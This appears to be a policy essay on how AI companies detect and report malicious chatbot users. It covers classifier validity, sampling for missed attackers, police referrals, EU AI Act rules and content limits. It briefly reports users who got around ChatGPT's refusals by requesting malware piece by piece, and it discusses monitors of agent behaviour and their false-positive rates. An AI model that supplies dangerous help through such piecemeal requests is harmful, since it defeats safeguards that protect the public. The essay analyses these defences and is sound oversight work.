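OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts on social media. The investigation led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts in Russia and to the website of a supposed Israeli institute, which carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Asking a chatbot to write a post about an institute is ordinary, and the evidence of deception came instead from the stolen papers, the links between the accounts and the operators' attempts to hide where they were.

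Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) similarly describes fraud cases in which people used ChatGPT alongside social media accounts while posing as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. A request for a polite letter from a law firm becomes much more suspicious once an investigator knows that the firm does not exist. Other operators reveal themselves by persisting after a refusal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language users who asked for malicious software piece by piece after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests.

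The same article reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. If a classifier flagged every conversation containing a scam message, about three-quarters of its flags could therefore be wrong, and most of the wrong ones would be for people trying to avoid being cheated.

Sometimes even a detailed request doesn't show whether a user is malicious. WDBO describes a case from an Anthropic misuse report in which a user wanted help with a grant proposal for research on mutations that would make a virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous pathogen. Checking whether the user worked at a real laboratory would probably reveal more about their intent than rereading the proposal.

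These successes do not show that companies can find lone attackers, who may have no website, no accomplices and only one account. In the Brazilian, Florida and San Francisco cases, the users had apparently stated a violent aim openly. If a lone attacker hides his purpose, a company has no network to trace and no explicit threat to detect, and may learn of him only if someone else reports him, as Doe says she did.

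Companies also write about the operations they found, so readers cannot tell from these reports how many they missed. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI rarely examines conversations on ChatGPT's business plans, which more than nine million people use.

### Whether companies should have to report more

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, he considers it unacceptable for companies to make that decision alone. A good argument for his position is that usually only the company can read a threat made to a chatbot, whereas a classmate or a stranger may see a threat on social media and report it. If the company doesn't report the threat, a teacher or an officer already worried about the person will never hear of it.

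Companies also have reasons not to report users, such as avoiding bad publicity or keeping users who value their privacy. A legal duty to report would counter these. OpenAI currently makes about one referral per six million weekly users, which suggests that it could report somewhat more people without overwhelming anyone.

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* opposes lowering the legal threshold for reporting users to the police. Its author, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, argues that innocent people would face police investigations and that companies would watch their users more closely. He also expects the rule to spread to email and messaging companies, which hold private writing too. Legislators could limit the duty to chatbots, on the ground that chatbots can supply plans as well as receive them. But Geist's worry about false reports is hard to dismiss. Michael German,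 a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that the police have often failed to respond properly to the reports they received.

The number of false reports would depend partly on how a duty to report was designed. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims arising from the shooting. If a company can lose a lawsuit for failing to report a killer but faces no penalty for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist, its lawyers will tell it to report both. A hundredfold increase in OpenAI's referrals would mean about 80,000 a year, nearly eight times as many as Britain's Prevent programme received in its record year, though OpenAI's would be spread over many countries.

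Geist would start by making companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. He points out that Canada's AI minister had to summon executives to learn OpenAI's policies. Governments can hardly set a sensible threshold without knowing how many people each option would affect, so this seems the right place to begin. But yearly totals would not be enough. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals is such a total, and it does not show whether the threshold is too high or too low. The police would also have to tell companies what they found, which the agencies that investigated TSA's cases rarely did.

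Geist also thinks people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. That is fair to the staff who had to decide in June 2025, but a company can follow a bad process. Disclosure alone does nothing for the next potential victims, and a government could require it and also ask companies to report the clearest threats.

A company could report uncertain cases to a threat assessment team, so that a report would not always lead to a police visit. Mother Jones describes these teams as groups of mental health and police specialists who gather information from several sources before deciding how to intervene. The team might learn from a school or a family that a user had access to guns, or that he was writing a play. It would need funding and would still investigate many people who had done nothing wrong, but it could correct some of the company's mistakes before they led to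 an arrest.

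## Validity standards for AI intent classifiers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its bans or police referrals are right. They would need better records to work this out, and the failures of earlier screening programmes show which records matter.

Psychologists and teachers have faced a similar problem for much longer, because schools and employers also use test scores to make serious decisions about people. Their main professional guidance is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US associations (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966. According to its first chapter, *Validity*, it is incorrect to call a test valid without naming a use, so an AI company needs separate evidence for each action it bases on a classifier's score.

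### Nine requirements

Each requirement in the table would have exposed a weakness in an earlier programme or test.

| Requirement | Weakness it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| A written definition of the intent measured | The Department of Homeland Security defended SPOT as a way to detect fear, although the programme's goal was to find people who intended harm |
| Labels independent of the classifier | TSA counted later watchlisting as a success for Quiet Skies, although the same suspicious link could lead to both |
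| Measured agreement between reviewers | SPOT officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours, and TSA had not tested whether officers saw the same cues |
| Reviewers who do not know which cases the classifier flagged | Officers in the 2011 SPOT study knew how each passenger had been selected |
| A random sample of unflagged accounts, reviewed in the same way | SPOT's database could not show how common a cue was among passengers whom officers had not flagged |
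| Tests on new populations, languages and model versions | Some lie detectors for text did no better than chance on a new topic |
| Precision over a range of base rates | One detector's precision fell from 89% to 7% as attacks became rarer |
| Error rates by group | TSA could not use its referral data to check complaints of racial profiling |
| Appeals fed back into the figures | Anthropic's successful appeals rose nearly 25-fold, and its published figures do not show why |

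Malicious intent has to be defined first, because nobody can count a classifier's errors without a definition. "A plan or settled wish to cause serious harm" is a start, but reviewers also need to know whether fraud counts as serious harm and how to label a user who threatens only himself.

*Validity* describes two faults a test can have. It may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or it may respond to something irrelevant. A classifier that looks for extremist ideology could miss a boy who is obsessed with massacres but has no ideology, and one that reacts to violent vocabulary could flag a novelist. Before collecting any data, a company can check for both faults by listing the attackers who might score low and the innocent users who might score high.

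The chapter also recommends listing every claim that a use of a test depends on and finding evidence for each one. For example, a company that uses a classifier to ban would-be attackers assumes that attackers write differently from other users, that its labels identify attackers correctly, that the classifier works in every language it covers, and that a ban makes an attack less likely. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for weak evidence for another. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the classifier flagged the right person, but she had a second account, so the ban achieved little.

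### Checking the reviewers

Percentage agreement overstates how reliable reviewers are when nearly every account is harmless. Two reviewers who each labelled a random 1% of accounts malicious would agree on about 98% of all accounts. A company should therefore use a measure that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

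*PreAct-Bench* asked people to read descriptions of an AI agent's actions that stopped just before any openly unethical step, and to judge whether the agent was heading for one. Agreement (alpha) averaged 0.464 and was only 0.359 for cybersecurity, even though those annotators had a background in the field. The study also dropped annotators whose answers were far from the intended ones, so agreement among everyone recruited may have been lower. A company that gets a similar result should find out why before it trusts the labels. Its definition may be unclear, or the conversations may not contain enough evidence to judge, in which case more training will not help.

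Reviewers can also agree for bad reasons. *Validity* gives the example of examiners who are supposed to mark an essay's content but may respond to the handwriting. An AI company could check for this by showing different reviewers the same conversation with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the user's religion, and seeing whether the verdicts differ.

The company can put flagged and unflagged accounts in one queue and hide the scores, so that reviewers do not know which accounts the classifier flagged. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so reviewers may stop reading carefully. The company should therefore add some scripted cases with known answers and measure how many reviewers catch.

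### New populations, groups and appeals

A classifier may do very badly on material unlike its training data. *PreAct-Bench* tested three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, on the same truncated descriptions. Their average F1 scores were between 0.18 and 0.26. Half the cases were unethical, so a program that flagged every case would have scored 0.67. A company should not assume that a classifier that detects open threats will also detect quiet preparation.

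Populations also change. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would reoffend. An investigation found that OxRec relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to change it or stop using it. AI companies release new models every few months, so they should repeat their tests with each new version of the classifier or chatbot.

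Measuring error rates by group takes large samples. If the true false positive rate were 0.1% in one language and 0.2% in another, testing 10,000 innocent users in each would produce about 10 and 20 flags, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing 100,000 in each would produce about 100 and 200 flags, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

A company may also not know its users' ethnicity or religion. The European Union partly addressed this problem in July 2026 by amending its AI Act to let companies use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment permits but does not require this kind of testing for systems outside the Act's "high-risk" category.

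Appeals are useful feedback, but the people who appeal are not typical of everyone a company bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and about 11 million of those bans were not appealed. Suppose Anthropic had independent reviewers examine a random sample of 1,000 unappealed bans, and they found 20 mistakes. That would imply about 220,000 wrongful bans in addition to the 42,000 that users had successfully appealed. The review would take a few weeks and would replace the present range of 42,000 to 1.2 million wrongful bans.

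### How many reviews it takes to find missed attackers

The most expensive requirement is the random sample of unflagged accounts. Suppose a share m of unflagged users are attackers whom the classifier missed. The chance that n randomly chosen accounts include none of them is:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≈ e^(−mn)

This chance falls to 5% when mn is about 3. If reviewers examine n accounts and find no attackers, the company can be 95% confident that the missed share is at most about 3/n. At that confidence level, a limit of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 reviews with no attackers found, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. At ten minutes each, three million reviews would occupy about 250 people for a year. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attacker they review. If they recognise only half, the company needs twice as many reviews.

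The hypothetical classifier screens 1.2 billion users, 1,200 of whom are planning serious violence. Even if three million reviews found no planner, as many as one in a million users could still be planners the classifier had missed. One in a million is 1,200 people, so the company could not rule out that the classifier had missed nearly every planner. To show that it had missed no more than 60, the company would need about 60 million reviews that found no planner.

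### Sampling by risk score

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of reviews. The company groups accounts by the classifier's score and reviews a larger share of the accounts in groups where it expects more attackers. It then scales up each group's result to the whole group.

The next example uses hypothetical numbers and concerns fraud, which is more common than planned violence. A company has 100 million users, and its classifier flags 50,000 of them. Reviewers who cannot see the scores examine 52,000 accounts from three groups.

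| Group | Accounts | Accounts reviewed | Fraudsters found | Estimated fraudsters in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 2,000 | 240 | 6,000 |
| Unflagged, with the highest scores | 950,000 | 20,000 | 63 | about 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 99 million | 30,000 | 0 | between 0 and 9,900 |

The classifier's precision is 240 / 2,000, or 12%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Estimating it took only 2,000 reviews, so a company has little excuse for not knowing the precision of its flags.

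Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. If the last group contains no fraudsters, the classifier flags 6,000 of about 9,000, or 67%. If it contains 9,900, the classifier flags 6,000 of 18,900, or 32%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the accounts that look safest, because there are so many of them. Reducing the upper limit for that group to 1,000 fraudsters would take about 300,000 reviews that found none.

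The design is still far better than a simple random sample of 52,000 accounts. If there were 10,000 fraudsters in all, such a sample would contain about five, compared with the 303 that reviewers found here.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of reviews needed only if missed fraudsters have fairly high scores. A classifier that does not recognise a new kind of fraud could put them all in the lowest-scoring group. If the company assumes nothing about which groups they are in, stratified sampling gives no better guarantee than simple random sampling with the same number of reviews. The company can reduce this risk by choosing some accounts for other reasons, such as complaints from victims or the scores of a very different model.

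Stratified sampling also changes whose privacy the company invades. In this example, reviewers would read the conversations of about 51,700 users who were not fraudsters. They would be about 70 times as likely to read the conversations of an unflagged user with a high score as those of a user in the last group. If the classifier screened for violence instead of fraud, the high scorers would include novelists, people in therapy and victims of abuse, whose conversations may be especially private.

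A company could remove names, limit how much of each conversation reviewers see and delete the reviewers' notes afterwards. It could ask for volunteers, but attackers would be unlikely to volunteer. It can't promise that the reviews are only for research, because a reviewer who found a detailed murder plan would have to act on it. The company should tell users about the sampling in advance and publish how many accounts its staff read.

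### Starting with known attackers

Known attackers are a much more efficient source of evidence about rare violence than a random sample of users. Suppose the police identify 20 attackers who used a chatbot, and the company finds that its classifier had flagged all 20 before they attacked. The company could then be 95% confident that the classifier misses at most 14% of attackers. A random sample large enough to support the same conclusion would be too expensive.

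The company would have to leave out anyone the police found through its own report, since the classifier could not have missed them. It should also count the flags the classifier raised at the time, because engineers may have used the same cases to improve later versions. The 20 attackers may still differ from people who were never caught, perhaps by having written more openly.

Testers who pose as attackers can provide more cases without reducing users' privacy, as the mock passengers did in the airport interview trial. But they can show only that the classifier catches people who behave like testers. The company could use both methods to estimate sensitivity, and blind reviews of flagged accounts to estimate precision.

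### EU rules on lie detectors and crime prediction

The Testing Standards are professional guidance. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported in June that a revised edition was on track for public comment in early autumn. The EU's AI Act is law, but it only partly applies to AI intent classifiers.

The Act permits AI lie detectors but classes them as high-risk when the authorities use them. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists "polygraphs or similar tools" among the high-risk systems for both law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's examples include software that analyses tiny facial movements to judge whether a suspect's answers are credible, and a system that border guards use while interviewing a traveller at an airport, much as iBorderCtrl's designers intended.

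Under the July 2026 amendment, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. They include requirements for good data, technical documentation and human oversight. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore buy a lie detector in November 2027 and use it for more than two years before the rules applied. Wernick and colleagues call the Act's accuracy requirements vague, so it is unclear whether a lie detector as weak as iBorderCtrl's would fail them.

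The Commission also treats as high-risk a police system that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation. An AI company does something similar when it looks for dangerous users. But the high-risk rules for law enforcement cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf, so they would not normally apply to a company that screens its own users for its own purposes.

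Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of police who predict terrorism only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

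The guidelines extend the ban to some private companies, such as those acting for the police or under a legal duty to predict particular crimes. They exclude a company that profiles customers for ordinary business or safety reasons, not to predict a specific offence. It is unclear which description fits an AI company that uses a classifier to find and report future murderers. The ban would be more likely to apply if an EU country required AI companies to assess which users might kill someone. Under the ban, the company would need evidence such as a user's stated plan, and could not rely on a score for how closely the user resembled past attackers.

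The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement. Companies therefore have little basis for predicting how regulators would treat an intent classifier.

Guidance written for AI leaves most choices to companies. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft four-stage method for designing AI evaluations, open for comment until 6 October (summarised in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The draft helps organisations build tests for their own purposes, so a company would still have to decide what counts as hostile intent and how many errors to tolerate.

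Pramod and colleagues propose a more specific approach of capping the false positive rate at what a company has the capacity to review. Their limit of 10% is reasonable for comparing monitors on a benchmark, but in a service with 1.2 billion users it would allow about 120 million false flags. They also warn that benchmark results probably overstate safety, because real attackers can invent methods the test's designers did not think of.

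### Matching the evidence to the action

*Validity* accepts that the amount and quality of evidence a test needs may depend on the stakes. Under a related principle in the Commission's guidelines, a platform that profiles users for safety falls outside the Act's separate ban on social scoring if the data are relevant and its response is not disproportionate to the user's misbehaviour. The table proposes what an AI company should know before it takes each action.

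| Action | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| More cautious answer | The request could help someone do serious harm, and the company has measured how often it gives harmless users a worse answer |
| Refusal | The company has also measured how often it refuses people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects |
| Human review | Flagged accounts contain a far higher share of attackers than unflagged ones |
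| Ban for hostile intent | The company has measured the precision of such bans in each major language, and users can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision |
| Police referral | Two reviewers have separately found facts in the user's own conduct that point to a plan or a serious wish to kill, and the company tracks what the police later find |

A company needs much less evidence to start giving cautious answers or refusals, because neither requires a claim about the person. A ban may not require one either. If someone has used the model to write malicious software, the company can close the account for breaking its rules and record that as the reason. It should not later count the ban as a correct detection of hostile intent.

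A police referral should depend on facts about the individual. A classifier's score can bring a conversation to a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer should be able to explain the referral without mentioning the score. For instance, the reviewer could explain that the user named a former colleague as a target and asked how to get a gun into her office. The user need not have given a date for the attack. If two reviewers disagree about a referral, they could pass the case to a threat assessment team.

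Following up referrals would take little extra work. If the police told OpenAI what they found in 200 cases, and 60 of those users had done something outside the chat that pointed to a plan, precision would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The police might refuse to share details of individual cases, but they could give totals to an independent auditor.

### The cost of waiting

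One objection is that people may die while a company validates its classifier. TSA made a similar argument for deploying SPOT early. An unfinished validation study would not excuse a company for ignoring an explicit plan to attack a school.

These standards do not require it to do that. A reviewer who reads a detailed plan relies on the plan itself and does not need to know the classifier's error rates. The company can also start giving more cautious answers straight away and have staff read the highest-scoring conversations. Both steps would produce data for the validation.

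The objection is stronger for ambiguous cases. Suppose a company could report another 10,000 users a year on weaker evidence, and the police would prevent half of the killings they were warned about. If one in 1,000 of those users would otherwise kill someone, each year of delay would lead to five preventable killings. If the share were one in 100,000, delay would lead to one preventable killing every 20 years. In both cases, reporting these users would lead the police to question nearly 10,000 people a year who were not going to kill anyone. Whether the company should wait depends on the share of these users who would kill someone, which it has not measured.

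An AI provider could begin by referring a random 500 flagged users to threat assessors and counting how many had a plan. If the assessors found none, the share with a plan would probably be at most about 0.6%, so one in 1,000 could still be a future killer. A small trial therefore could not show that the reports were worthless, but it could show whether assessors often found something serious and how much the enquiries harmed innocent users.

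Acting too early can also lead to deaths, by overloading the police with weak reports and deterring users from revealing their plans. A temporary measure may also become permanent. TSA deployed SPOT in 2006 and still had valid evidence for only eight of its 36 cues in 2017, according to GAO. A company that lowers its referral threshold before validating the new one should set a date for restoring the old threshold unless the evidence supports the change.

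### Options that need less inference

Some precautions do not require a company to infer a user's intent. One is to limit content for everyone. Under OpenAI's new limits, for example, ChatGPT will not describe which weapons the attackers used in past mass attacks or how they got them. Constantin reports that teenagers will also get no practical information about weapons or security systems, even if their question looks harmless and their account shows no sign of violent intent.

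Such limits avoid the base-rate problem because the company doesn't accuse anyone. They are also easier to test than an intent classifier, since reviewers can check whether an answer contains forbidden detail without knowing who asked. However, they restrict every legitimate user. People can still ask about an attack's effects on victims and about warning signs, but a 17-year-old who wants to learn how alarms work has to look elsewhere. Attackers can also still find some of the forbidden detail online. OpenAI planned to introduce the limits over the weeks after its announcement, so nobody has yet had time to measure whether they prevent violence.

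Content limits work best when the information is dangerous, hard to find, and needed by few people. They are much less suitable for computer security, where defenders need many of the same answers as attackers. They also do nothing to identify a user who has decided to kill someone and needs no instructions.

If OpenAI had verified its users' identities, the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have found it harder to keep a second account after the ban. But identity checks don't reveal what someone plans to do. People with no criminal record can pass them, and others can borrow or steal an identity.

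OpenAI already uses signals such as behaviour to predict whether a user is under 18, and keeps updating the prediction. Adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company. A document can correct a wrong inference about age, but it can't prove that a user is harmless.

If a service with a billion adult users wrongly treated just 1% of them as teenagers, 10 million adults would have to confirm their age or accept the limits. Some would have no suitable document, and others would not want to link their identity to private conversations. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* notes that people have previously used child safety as a reason to weaken privacy protections. A company could reduce the harm by deleting the document and storing only the result of the check.

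Vetted access for professionals is the best of these options for computer security. The identification and work details that OpenAI's scheme requires are harder to fake than a typed claim of permission. A vetted tester would not have to justify each request, and the company could keep stricter limits for everyone else.

Vetting also runs into the base-rate problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and the company rejects eight of them along with 5% of the honest applicants. It would reject about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2% of rejected applicants would be attackers, and it would still approve two attackers. Wrongful rejections do less harm than wrongful bans or police referrals, because a rejected applicant keeps an ordinary account and can apply again with better documents. But the two approved attackers would have access to more dangerous help than before, so the company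 should still monitor what vetted users do.

The scheme could also shut out people who do useful work without an employer to vouch for them, such as students and volunteers who maintain free software. Companies could accept other evidence, such as a public record of fixing vulnerabilities or a reference from a software project. Companies should also publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of work, and how often vetted users are found to misuse their access.
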